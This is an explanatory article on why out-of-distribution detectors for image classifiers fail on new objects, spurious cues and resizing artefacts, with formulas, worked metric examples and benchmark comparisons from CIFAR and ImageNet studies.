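# Why out-of-distribution detectors fail on new objects and spurious cues, and how to test them

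## What does an out-of-distribution detector do, and how is it measured?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a machine-learning model learned in training. For each input, an OOD detector either accepts the model's answer or rejects the input as unknown. Researchers have also tried OOD detection on text and speech, but nearly all the evidence on how detectors fail comes from image classification.

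The need for a rejection rule follows from how a classifier works. A classifier with $K$ classes turns an image $x$ into $K$ numbers $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, called logits, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

These probabilities always add up to 1 over the known classes, so none is left for "something else". In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie and has to label it as some dish. Classifiers often assign a high probability to one class even for such inputs. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and it gave its top-ranked digit an average probability of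 91%. A confident mistake like this is harmless in a food app but dangerous in a car, where Yang and colleagues would have the system warn the driver and hand over control.

### New classes and changed appearances

An in-distribution (ID) input shows one of the known classes, and an OOD input shows none of them. If $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{ID}}$ is the set of known labels, an image with true label $y$ is OOD when $y \notin \mathcal{Y}_{\text{ID}}$. For example, a picture of an apple is OOD for a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. This example comes from *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large public benchmark of detectors (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023).

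Test images can differ from the training images in two ways. Under semantic shift, what the image shows changes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives an airplane, for which no available label is right. Under covariate shift, the class stays the same but the appearance changes, as in a blurry photo of a dog or a street photographed at night. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes the night case, where a model that learned from daytime pictures may do badly. Both images are still ID by the definition above. Some authors use "OOD" more broadly and want a detector to flag changed appearance too; which definition is better depends mostly on what the classifier is for.

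The two shifts usually occur together. Images of new classes have different pixel values, so a semantic shift also changes the distribution of the inputs. Tests usually take one dataset as ID and another, with different classes, as OOD. The second dataset's images generally come from different cameras and are cropped and resized differently. A detector that separates the two datasets may be responding to the new classes or to these differences in appearance, and its score would be the same in either case.

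Researchers also grade OOD inputs by difficulty, calling classes near-OOD if they closely resemble the known ones and far-OOD if they don't. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues put everyday objects from two similar collections (CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet) in the near group, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes in the far group. But the definitions vary. The benchmark's first version, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near-OOD sets as those with only semantic shift and far-OOD sets as those that also had an obvious change of style. For ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, the later version sorted the test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them instead of by meaning. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) notes the inconsistency and observes that "near" typically just means hard. Better results on far-OOD inputs therefore don't by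 themselves establish that a detector responds to distance in meaning.

### Four scores

Most detectors compute a detection score $S(x)$, where higher means more likely ID, and accept the input if $S(x) \geq \tau$ for some threshold $\tau$. Practitioners usually set $\tau$ so that a high share of ID inputs, say 95%, passes, which requires no OOD data. Detectors differ in their choice of $S$. Four choices serve as common baselines, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still compares its method with all of them. All four are post-hoc methods, which compute $S$ from a trained classifier without retraining it.

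The oldest is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \, p_k(x)$$

The score can still detect OOD inputs despite the result of their noise experiment, because it only has to be lower for OOD inputs than for ID inputs. A network that assigns 91% confidence to noise may assign 99% to real digits. In their tests, the ranking was fairly good even where the probabilities were absurd if taken literally.

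Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, argued that the softmax discards useful information. Their score uses the logits directly:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}$$

Strictly speaking, the "energy" is the negative of this quantity, and the sign here keeps higher scores on the ID side. A small example brings out the difference from the softmax. Suppose that a three-class model gives one image the logits $(5, 1, 0)$ and another image the logits $(2, -2, -3)$. For the first image the maximum softmax probability is

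$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + e^1 + e^0} = \frac{148.4}{152.1} \approx 0.976$$

The second image has the same softmax probability, because its logits are those of the first with 3 subtracted from each, and the subtraction cancels between numerator and denominator. The energy score is $\log 152.1 \approx 5.02$ for the first image and 3 lower, about $2.02$, for the second. A threshold of 3 on the energy score accepts the first image and rejects the second, while no threshold on the softmax probability can separate them.

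In general, $\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$, so the softmax score measures how far the top logit stands out from the rest and doesn't depend on how large the logits are overall. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in two real images, a CIFAR-10 picture and a photographed house number, which had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. They attribute the energy gap to ordinary training, which raises the energy score on the training data. That training includes no OOD images, so whether the score stays low on them has to be tested.

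The remaining two scores go one step further back, to the features: the vector $\phi(x)$ of numbers in the network's second-to-last layer, from which it computes the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ over the training images, and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that describes how features spread around their class means. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

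$$S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_c \, (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales each direction by how much the training features vary along it. A deviation of 2 from the mean adds 1 to the squared distance in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, but adds 16 where it is 0.5.

This treats every class as a Gaussian cloud, and all the clouds as having the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test of normality on real features and the features failed it. Their alternative drops the clouds. It scales each feature vector to length 1, giving $z = \phi(x)/\|\phi(x)\|$, and measures the distance to the $k$-th closest training image:

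$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\|z - z_{(k)}\|$$

The CIFAR-10 experiments used $k = 50$. The drawback is that the detector has to store the features of the training images and search them for every new input.

### Training with outliers

All four scores leave the classifier as it is. Outlier exposure changes the classifier itself. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took a trained network and continued its training on two streams of images: the usual labelled ones, and a large auxiliary set that they assumed to be OOD. The loss is

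$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \text{aux}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')\Big]$$

with $\lambda = 0.5$ in the image experiments. The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over the $K$ classes. With three classes, an even prediction costs $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, and the confident prediction from the logits $(5, 1, 0)$ costs about 3.02. Training therefore flattens the predictions on auxiliary images, and the hope is that other unknown images will get flat predictions too, so that their maximum softmax probability drops.

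Whether this works depends on the auxiliary images. For the CIFAR classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a varied collection from the web, after removing the pictures that also appear in CIFAR. When they used noise-distorted images as the outliers instead, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and detected new OOD inputs no better than before.

### AUROC and FPR95

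The standard measure for comparing detectors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold varies, so AUROC does not depend on the choice of any one threshold. It equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and chance is 50%.

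FPR95 measures a detector at a single threshold, the one at which it accepts 95% of ID inputs. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) defines it as the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at that threshold. A lower value is better.

For example, suppose five ID images score 9, 8, 7, 6 and 3, and four OOD images score 5, 4, 2 and 1. AUROC is computed over all 20 pairs of one ID and one OOD image. The ID images at 9, 8, 7 and 6 each score higher than all four OOD images, which gives 16 pairs, and the ID image at 3 scores higher than two of them, which gives 2 more. AUROC is therefore 18/20, or 90%. (A tie would count as half a pair.) For FPR95, accepting at least 95% of five ID images means accepting all five, so the threshold drops to 3. The OOD images at 5 and 4 are then accepted too, so FPR95 is 2/4, or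 50%.

So a detector can rank nine pairs in ten correctly and still let half the unknown inputs through, in this example because one ID image has a low score. Real detectors give similar results. Liu and colleagues measured an AUROC of 90.90% and an FPR95 of 51.04% for the maximum softmax probability on a CIFAR-10 network, averaged over six OOD test sets. Switching to the energy score cut FPR95 by 18 points, to 33.01%, but raised AUROC by only about one point, to 91.88%, so the choice of metric affects how large the improvement looks.

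Papers also differ on which group counts as "positive". Hendrycks and colleagues count OOD inputs as positive, which leaves AUROC unchanged but makes FPR95 the share of ID inputs wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. With the nine scores above, the detector must reject every image scoring up to 5 to catch all four OOD images, so it also rejects one of the five ID images. FPR95 is therefore 20%, compared with 50% under the other convention.

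Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on the same network architecture and averaged the results over three training runs. The figures are AUROC in per cent, and ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet-200, near-OOD | ImageNet-200, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 83.3 | 90.1 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 82.5 | 90.9 |
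| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 74.7 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 81.6 | 93.2 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | 84.8 | 89.0 |

No method is best on every dataset. The energy score did much better than the plain softmax by FPR95 in its own paper, but here the two are about level. Mahalanobis distance does much worse on the larger dataset. Outlier exposure has a clear lead on CIFAR-10, but some of that lead may come from using auxiliary images from the same source as a test set. Those images and Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets, both came from ImageNet, though their classes did not overlap.

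### Two ways to go wrong

The first failure occurs when a detector reacts to low-level differences between datasets. If a classifier learned dogs from crisp, tightly cropped photographs, its detector might give a blurry dog a low score and reject it, but accept a crisp, tightly cropped raccoon. If all the OOD test images are blurry, this detector will appear to work very well.

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much recognising a dataset can inflate a detector's result. They fitted detectors on OOD images and tested them on either other images from the same OOD dataset or an OOD dataset not used for fitting. A linear detector on the features of CIFAR-100 classifiers had an AUROC of 94.51% on the same dataset and 74.70% on the unused one, below the 80.84% from a score fitted to no OOD data. The basic scores above are not fitted to OOD data, so the size of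 that drop does not apply to them.

The second failure occurs when a detector accepts an unknown object because the scene around it is familiar. For example, a classifier might learn to recognize cows from photographs taken in green pastures. The cow's body is a core feature, meaning it is part of what makes the animal a cow. The grass is a spurious feature, meaning it appears with cows in the training photographs but is not part of what a cow is. A tractor in a green pasture is a spurious OOD input because it has the grass but no cow. A classifier that relied on the grass will label the tractor "cow" with high confidence, and the detector will accept it.

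## Why did near-perfect detectors fail once test images were sorted by meaning?

For several years, researchers tested detectors by calling one dataset ID and every other dataset OOD. In 2017, Liang and colleagues used a version of this test that many later papers copied. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and took OOD images from Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of everyday objects), two collections of scenes called LSUN and iSUN, and random noise. CIFAR images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so they cropped or shrank the larger photographs to fit. The right answer for a test image depended only on which collection it came from, so a dog from Tiny ImageNet counted as OOD even though a dog from CIFAR-10 counted as ID.

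### An early objection

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argued that these tests measured the wrong thing. A good classifier should cope with a change of camera or image compression, so a detector shouldn't get credit for flagging one. They also noticed that Tiny ImageNet contains dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are all CIFAR-10 classes. In their view, what counts as an anomaly depends on the task. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a scene classifier, but an object classifier should recognise the bed.

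To back this up, they built a detector that uses no information about objects, a mixture of three Gaussian curves fitted to the pixel values of CIFAR-10 one colour channel at a time. They measured its average precision, which is the share of flagged images that are OOD, averaged over thresholds. Random guessing scores about 50% when the two datasets are equally large. The detector scored 99.0% on shrunken Tiny ImageNet images, 96.8% on cropped ones, 99.8% on shrunken LSUN images and 99.2% on iSUN. It did badly only on cropped LSUN images (58.1%), most of which are patches of nearly uniform colour. Even on those, a measure of how many edges an image contains scored about 87.5%.

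They instead trained on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, treated the tenth as OOD, and repeated this for each class. All the images come from one dataset, which removes most of the low-level cues. Chance is now 10%, because one test image in ten is OOD. The pixel model scored 11.2%, so it had almost no useful cues left. The maximum softmax probability scored 34.9%, clearly better than chance but far below detectors' scores on the old tests.

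Holding out classes doesn't remove every shortcut. Ahmed and Courville point out that people usually photograph ringneck snakes in someone's hand and race cars on a track, so a detector could still react to the hand or the track. They recommend holding out many classes in turn so that the result doesn't depend on one such coincidence.

### Sorting the images by what they show

Two years later, *Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) kept the old datasets but changed the labels. Its benchmark, SC-OOD, labels each test image as ID or OOD by what it shows, regardless of which dataset it came from.

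They first moved every class that matched a known class to the ID side. For example, Tiny ImageNet's golden retrievers, Chihuahuas and standard poodles all became ID for CIFAR-10, which has a dog class. They then went through the remaining classes by hand, since an image with another label can still contain a known object, such as a dog sitting in a bucket.

With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, this sorting moved 1,207 of the 10,000 Tiny ImageNet images from OOD to ID. That is about 12%, but the paper's introduction gives the overlap as around 15% and doesn't explain the difference. The overlap depends heavily on the known classes. Only 2 of 10,000 LSUN scenes count as ID for CIFAR-10, but 2,429 do for CIFAR-100, presumably because CIFAR-100 has classes for furniture and LSUN has many pictures of rooms.

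Yang and colleagues then ran three published detectors on both the old test and the new one, using the networks that the detectors' developers had released. The first was the energy score. The second was ODIN, from Liang and colleagues, which softens the softmax and slightly alters each image to raise its top probability, because the alteration tends to raise it more for ID images than for OOD ones. The third was maximum classifier discrepancy (MCD), which trains two classifiers on one network to disagree about unlabelled OOD images.

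All three detectors were almost perfect on the old test. On the new one, FPR95 rose from 0.46% to 55.0% for ODIN, from 1.56% to 50.6% for the energy score, and from 0.01% to 68.6% for MCD. Yang and colleagues concluded that existing detectors are extremely sensitive to low-level differences between data sources and ignore what the images show.

### How much can relabelling explain?

The new labels alone could cause a drop this large. Suppose a detector gives every CIFAR-10 image a higher score than every Tiny ImageNet image but can't tell one Tiny ImageNet class from another. On the old test, its FPR95 is 0% and its AUROC is 100%.

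On the new test there are 11,207 ID images: 10,000 from CIFAR-10 and 1,207 from Tiny ImageNet. To accept 95% of them, the detector has to accept about 10,647. The CIFAR-10 images supply the first 10,000, and the other 647 have to come from the 1,207 Tiny ImageNet images, which is 53.6% of them. Since the detector can't tell these from the rest of Tiny ImageNet, it also accepts 53.6% of the OOD images. Its AUROC falls much less, because it still ranks the CIFAR-10 images correctly and does no worse than chance on the others:

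$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{10{,}000 \times 1 + 1{,}207 \times 0.5}{11{,}207} \approx 94.6\%$$

An FPR95 of about 54% is close to what ODIN and the energy score got, but the AUROCs don't fit. Yang and colleagues report 88.8% for ODIN, 90.4% for the energy score and 88.9% for MCD. Even if the imaginary detector ranked all 1,207 moved images below every other Tiny ImageNet image, its AUROC would still be 10,000/11,207, or 89.2%. ODIN and MCD are below that minimum, and the energy score is barely above it. So the detectors must also have become worse at telling CIFAR-10 from Tiny ImageNet, which relabelling can't cause.

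### The image files had changed too

The explanation is in the paper's appendix. Besides relabelling, Yang and colleagues replaced the Tiny ImageNet test images with the validation images, whose labels are public, and shrank them by a different method. They measured the detectors after each change. Each cell gives FPR95, then AUROC, in per cent.

| Test | ODIN | Energy | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old test images | 0.46 / 99.8 | 1.56 / 99.5 | 0.01 / 99.9 |
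| Validation images instead | 14.3 / 97.3 | 22.8 / 95.9 | 59.1 / 93.3 |
| Smoother resizing as well | 49.9 / 88.3 | 45.6 / 90.2 | 61.5 / 89.3 |
| Relabelling as well | 55.0 / 88.8 | 50.6 / 90.4 | 68.6 / 88.9 |

Relabelling added only 5 to 7 points to FPR95, and AUROC rose slightly for two of the three detectors. For ODIN, the change in resizing had by far the largest effect. But the size of each effect depends on the order of the steps, so relabelling may still be important. Yang and colleagues relabelled the images after the detectors had lost their near-perfect separation of the two datasets. If they had relabelled the old files first, that step alone could have taken ODIN to around 54%, by the calculation above.

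MCD lost nearly all of its detection ability at the first step, when only the set of images changed. Its training procedure probably explains this. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy* (2019) trains the method on the unlabelled test images and then scores it on the same images. The 0.01% is therefore weak evidence of how MCD handles images it hasn't seen.

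Nearest-neighbour resizing had left the old test images grainy and jagged, because it copies one pixel of the original for each pixel of the small image and discards the rest. Yang and colleagues instead used bilinear resizing, which blends neighbouring pixels and gives a smoother image that looks more like CIFAR. A detector could do fairly well on the old test by reacting to the grain.

Other researchers had found problems in the same files. *CSI* (2020) reports that incorrect resizing had left artefacts in the shrunken LSUN and ImageNet images released with ODIN, and that simple statistics of the input are enough to detect them. The paper also provides repaired versions. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (Techapanurak, Suganuma and Okatani, 2019) reports a different flaw in the cropped images, a black frame two pixels wide. Removing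 the frame lowered ODIN's AUROC on cropped LSUN images from 97.8% to 94.6% for one CIFAR-10 network. The frame mattered less than the resizing, and it didn't change the paper's ranking of the methods.

The cleanest evidence on resizing comes from *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (Anirudh and Thiagarajan, 2022), which shrank the same 10,000 LSUN photographs in four ways, so that only the resampling differed. The known classes were those of CIFAR-10. The table gives FPR95 in per cent. The Gram-matrix detector checks whether the correlations between a network's features look like those on the training images. AMP, the paper's own method, compares an image with several random training images and measures how much the predictions vary.

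| Detector | Nearest-neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 41.5 | 47.8 | 45.5 | 45.3 |
| Energy | 28.6 | 34.5 | 33.0 | 32.0 |
| Gram matrices | 1.8 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 46.3 |
| AMP | 7.1 | 13.0 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

The Gram-matrix detector looks nearly perfect on the grainy images but does no better than the plain softmax on the smooth ones. The other detectors lose only a few points, so sensitivity to resizing varies a lot between methods. It also varies with the known classes. When Anirudh and Thiagarajan used CIFAR-100 instead, the energy score went from 52.4% with nearest-neighbour resizing to 84.9% with bilinear.

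Smoother resizing may not remove every artefact. *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) also reports severe artefacts from linear interpolation, and uses the Lanczos method instead to avoid them. In the table above, though, bilinear images are about as hard as Lanczos ones. Image libraries differ in how well they smooth a picture before shrinking it, which may explain the disagreement.

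### A coherent split doesn't make a detector attend to meaning

"Semantically coherent" tests sort images by meaning, but a detector can still do well on them without identifying what the images show, because most of the ID images come from one dataset and most of the OOD images come from others. In the CIFAR-10 version of SC-OOD, four of the six OOD sources contain no known objects or almost none.

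The next table compares the energy score, as Yang and colleagues measured it on a newly trained network, with the imaginary detector that recognises only datasets. CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images come from the same source, so we assume that the imaginary detector can't tell them apart at all. The last two columns show FPR95 in per cent.

| OOD source | Images moved to ID | Energy | Dataset recogniser |
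|---|---|---|---|
| Texture (surface patterns) | 0 of 5,640 | 52.1 | 0 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0 of 26,032 | 30.6 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 of 10,000 | 57.0 | 95 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1,207 of 10,000 | 57.8 | 53.6 |
| LSUN | 2 of 10,000 | 50.6 | 0 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 1,305 of 36,500 | 52.2 | 56.7 |
| Average | | 50.0 | 34.2 |

On the network used for this table, none of the methods that Yang and colleagues compared had a better average than the dataset recogniser. Their proposed training method came closest, with 36.2%, and on a second network it slightly beat the recogniser, with 31.3%. The recogniser's average AUROC would be about 89.8%, and on the first network only the proposed method beat that, with 93.8%. No real detector behaves quite like the recogniser, but the comparison shows that an average over the six sources is hard to interpret, because a method could improve it a lot by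 getting better at recognising Texture and LSUN as foreign datasets.

The sorting also relies on judging that the moved images look much like CIFAR-10. The remaining differences in appearance seem to matter, although Yang and colleagues call them negligible. In their tests, a plain classifier got 95.02% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, but 92.54% once the moved Tiny ImageNet images were added, which works out at about 72% on the moved images alone. Some of these are hard because the known object is a small part of the picture. A detector that rejected some of them would be catching real classifier mistakes, but the benchmark would count each rejection as an error.

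### Similar classes are a separate difficulty

Near-OOD classes are hard to detect however the test is built. CIFAR-100 needed no relabelling because its classes don't overlap with those of CIFAR-10, and it offers few low-level cues. The energy score still accepted 57.0% of its images, about the same share as for Tiny ImageNet. In Ahmed and Courville's hold-out tests, the difficulty varied by class. The maximum softmax probability reached an average precision of 49.1% with deer as the unknown class but only 14.1% with automobiles, barely above the 10% expected from random guessing, probably because the classifier had learned trucks and classified the cars as trucks.

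A high FPR95 on a re-sorted test can therefore have either cause. A detector that fails on automobiles may depend on low-level cues, or it may respond to the object itself and still fail to distinguish it from a truck. Testing for dependence on low-level cues requires keeping the objects fixed and changing the image files, as the resizing experiment did.

### Do newer detectors still fail?

These comparisons used detectors from 2017 to 2020, but many later ones also do badly on the re-sorted test. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several of these later detectors in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, averaging results over the six sources. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, FPR95 was 56.5% for ReAct, which caps unusually large activations inside the network, and 46.6% for LogitNorm, which fixes the overall size of the logits during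 training. Neither improved on an ordinary classifier that Peng and colleagues trained, which got 46.0%. AMP, which like ReAct and LogitNorm uses no extra images, had already reached 36.8% in 2022.

The large gains have come from methods that also train on unlabelled images, some of which show known classes. PSA, a method from Peng and colleagues, cut FPR95 to 13.1% and raised AUROC to 97.5%. Both figures are far better than the imaginary dataset recogniser's, so PSA must be separating at least some known objects from unknown ones within the same source. However, PSA had an advantage because its unlabelled images came from Tiny ImageNet, which is also one of the six test sources.

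CIFAR-100 remains much harder. PSA's FPR95 was 60.4% with the softmax score and 32.7% with a modified energy score, while its AUROC was about 85% with both. ReAct accepted 78.0% of the OOD images and LogitNorm accepted 82.6%. Peng and colleagues ran these comparisons only on the re-sorted test, so the results show that the test is still difficult, but not how much each newer detector would gain from the grain in the old files.

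## Should a detector react to new objects, to changed appearance, or to both?

The resizing experiment changed the image files but kept the same objects. The reverse experiment requires thousands of images that look as much like the training set as possible but show none of its classes. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) assembled such a set for classifiers trained on ImageNet.

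### New classes in familiar-looking photographs

ImageNet's 1,000 classes are a small part of ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 categories. All the images went through the same collection process, so new classes from the larger collection should differ little from the known ones in source. But the categories form a tree taken from WordNet, a database that files each noun under a more general one, so they overlap, and pictures of a known class can appear under several names. Yang and colleagues therefore removed each known class together with everything above and below it in the tree. For example, they removed "frozen dessert" because it is above ice cream, a known class.

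They also removed all living things, because the tree is unreliable there. For example, "herbivore" contains pictures of cattle but is not above "cattle" in the tree. They dropped some classes because a network that learns to tell dogs from vehicles may have learned "animal" rather than "dog", and a cat is then arguably a known animal with an unusual appearance.

Some of the remaining classes still looked like known ones. Violas resemble violins, and nearly every picture labeled "aqualung" shows a scuba diver, which is a known class. Yang and colleagues spent 20 hours choosing classes by hand and 6 more removing images with doubtful labels, which left 31,807 images in 637 classes. None of the classes are living things, so the dataset can't test whether a detector flags an unknown animal among ImageNet's many known ones.

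They then ran nine post-hoc detectors on 13 convolutional networks, the standard design for image classifiers at the time. To test changed appearance, they used three existing sets of images of known classes: ImageNet-C (photographs with added blur, noise and other corruptions), ImageNet-R (depictions such as paintings, cartoons and toys) and ImageNet-Sketch. The table gives AUROC in per cent. The first three columns compare these changed images with new classes from ImageNet-OOD. The last two use ordinary ImageNet photographs of the known classes. OpenImage-O is an older set of new classes, hand-picked from a different photo collection.

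| Detector | ImageNet-C v. ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R v. ImageNet-OOD | Sketch v. ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet v. OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 | 79.8 | 84.6 |
| Largest logit | 52.3 | 40.4 | 41.0 | 80.5 | 87.9 |
| Largest cosine | 55.4 | 36.3 | 38.0 | 80.7 | 85.8 |
| Energy | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 | 79.9 | 87.6 |
| ViM | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 | 79.8 | 88.9 |
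| ASH-B | 51.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 | 79.5 | 90.1 |
| ReAct | 41.4 | 35.0 | 36.9 | 63.4 | 82.7 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 | 59.3 | 76.0 |

(ViM combines the logits with a measure of how far the features stray from the directions that training features mostly use. ASH-B deletes most of the activations in a late layer and sets the rest to a single value.)

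No detector reaches 50% on ImageNet-R or on the sketches. The energy score's 38.9% means that a painting or cartoon of a known class scores lower than a photograph of an unknown class in about 61% of pairs. Plain softmax does best in all three columns, so changes in appearance cause more errors in the more elaborate detectors.

The elaborate detectors add little on new classes, as the last two columns show. ASH-B beats the softmax by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but falls slightly behind it on ImageNet-OOD, where the best of the nine detectors gains 0.9 points. Yang and colleagues looked at the images on which the detectors disagreed most and found that ViM tended to reject pictures that resembled textures, while ASH-B tended to reject pictures containing text. OpenImage-O seems to have more of both kinds of picture than ImageNet-OOD.

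ReAct's low figure may be due more to its settings than to its principle. Yang and colleagues used the settings that each method's developers had recommended, on all 13 networks. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues tuned each method on separate validation images, and ReAct beat the softmax on near-OOD classes with one standard network, ResNet-50, though by only 1.4 points.

### Are cartoons simply further away?

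A cartoon may differ more from a photograph than photographs of two different objects differ from each other, in which case any sensible detector would give the cartoon a lower score. To test this, Yang and colleagues measured distance with a separate network trained without labels on other photographs. They split ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD into 100 groups each by distance to the nearest ImageNet image, then computed AUROC for each group against ordinary ImageNet images.

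At similar distances, the energy score, ViM and ReAct all detected the ImageNet-R images more easily than the new classes. For the energy score, a straight line through the groups starts at an AUROC of about 86% for ImageNet-R and 77% for ImageNet-OOD. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, although they do for the plain softmax. The comparison depends on how good the distance measure is, but it makes the simple version of the objection hard to defend.

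A single photograph of an ostrich shows the same effect. The classifier recognised it with nearly 100% confidence, and all the detectors Yang and colleagues tried on it ranked it above 99% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD. When they zoomed in, the classifier was still 98% confident, and its softmax score ranked the photograph above 95.3% of those images. But the energy score ranked it above only 83.7% of them, ViM above 61.6% and ReAct above 61.4%.

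They also ran detectors on networks with random weights. Such a network has learned no classes, so nothing is in-distribution for it and AUROC should be near 50%, as it was on ImageNet-OOD. But the detectors classed blurred images as OOD and noisy ones as ID, so part of their reaction to appearance doesn't depend on what the network has learned.

The most telling figures for a user are the shares of correctly classified images that each detector rejects. At a threshold that rejects 75% of ImageNet-OOD, the softmax score also rejects 18% of the correctly classified ordinary photographs and 41.9% of the correctly classified ImageNet-R images. The energy score rejects 19.3% and 61.2%, and ViM rejects 22.2% and 68.8%.

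### What should happen to a cartoon dog?

Whether those rejections are mistakes depends on what the detector is for. Suppose that two classifiers, both trained on photographs of dogs and other animals, receive a cartoon of a dog. Classifier A labels it "dog" and classifier B labels it "cat". Three rules for the detector give these answers:

| Rule | Classifier A is right | Classifier B is wrong |
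|---|---|---|
| New-class detection | Accept | Accept |
| Failure detection | Accept | Reject |
| Full-spectrum detection | Accept | Accept |

New-class detection depends only on the object's class, so a cartoon dog still counts as a dog. This is the right target for a system that collects unfamiliar objects to learn later, since blurry photos of dogs would not help it learn a new class. Each image also has the same correct answer whichever classifier is used, so researchers can compare detectors across classifiers. The drawback is that the detector has to accept B's incorrect label, "cat".

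Failure detection avoids choosing between new objects and changed appearance. *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) proposes that a detector should reject whatever the deployed classifier would get wrong. If $f(x)$ is the classifier's label and $y$ is the true label, the detector should accept $x$ when $f(x) = y$ and reject it otherwise. It should therefore always reject new classes, along with misclassified photographs from the original dataset.

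Averly and Chao mainly argue that no blanket policy for changed appearance makes sense. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 36.2% of ImageNet-R correctly, while a ResNet-50 from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, classified 60.6% correctly. Accepting all these images lets many errors through. Rejecting them all discards many correct answers, and the better the classifier, the more it discards. Averly and Chao treat the other policies as special cases. Accepting every known object is right if the classifier never errs on images with changed appearance. Rejecting all such images, as proposed for one extension of ODIN, is right only if the classifier gets every one of them wrong.

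The drawback is that the correct answer now depends on both the classifier and the image. If A replaces B, the correct answer for the cartoon dog changes from "reject" to "accept", although the image is the same. Users also can no longer tell from a rejection whether the object is new or merely hard to recognise.

Full-spectrum detection counts the same answers as correct as new-class detection does, but its test also includes known classes whose appearance has changed, such as the cartoon dog. Standard tests include only ordinary images of the known classes, so a detector can reject every cartoon dog without lowering its score. Zhang and colleagues argue for including such images because a person sorting dogs from cars wouldn't call an oddly lit dog unknown. They also argue that engineers' work to make classifiers cope with new conditions is wasted if the detector then withholds the answers.

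Full-spectrum detection still requires accepting B's wrong answer. Its defenders can reply that B is at fault and that the solution is a better classifier. Building one is a reasonable research goal, but it doesn't help someone who has to use B today.

### The choice changes which detector wins

Plain softmax was the best failure detector in every comparison Yang and colleagues ran. With ordinary ImageNet photographs and ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was 86.9%, against 84.1% for the largest logit. The largest logit was 0.7 points ahead when the task was to detect new classes. Averly and Chao also found that softmax was generally best at detecting misclassified images of known classes, but they found no clear winner on new classes.

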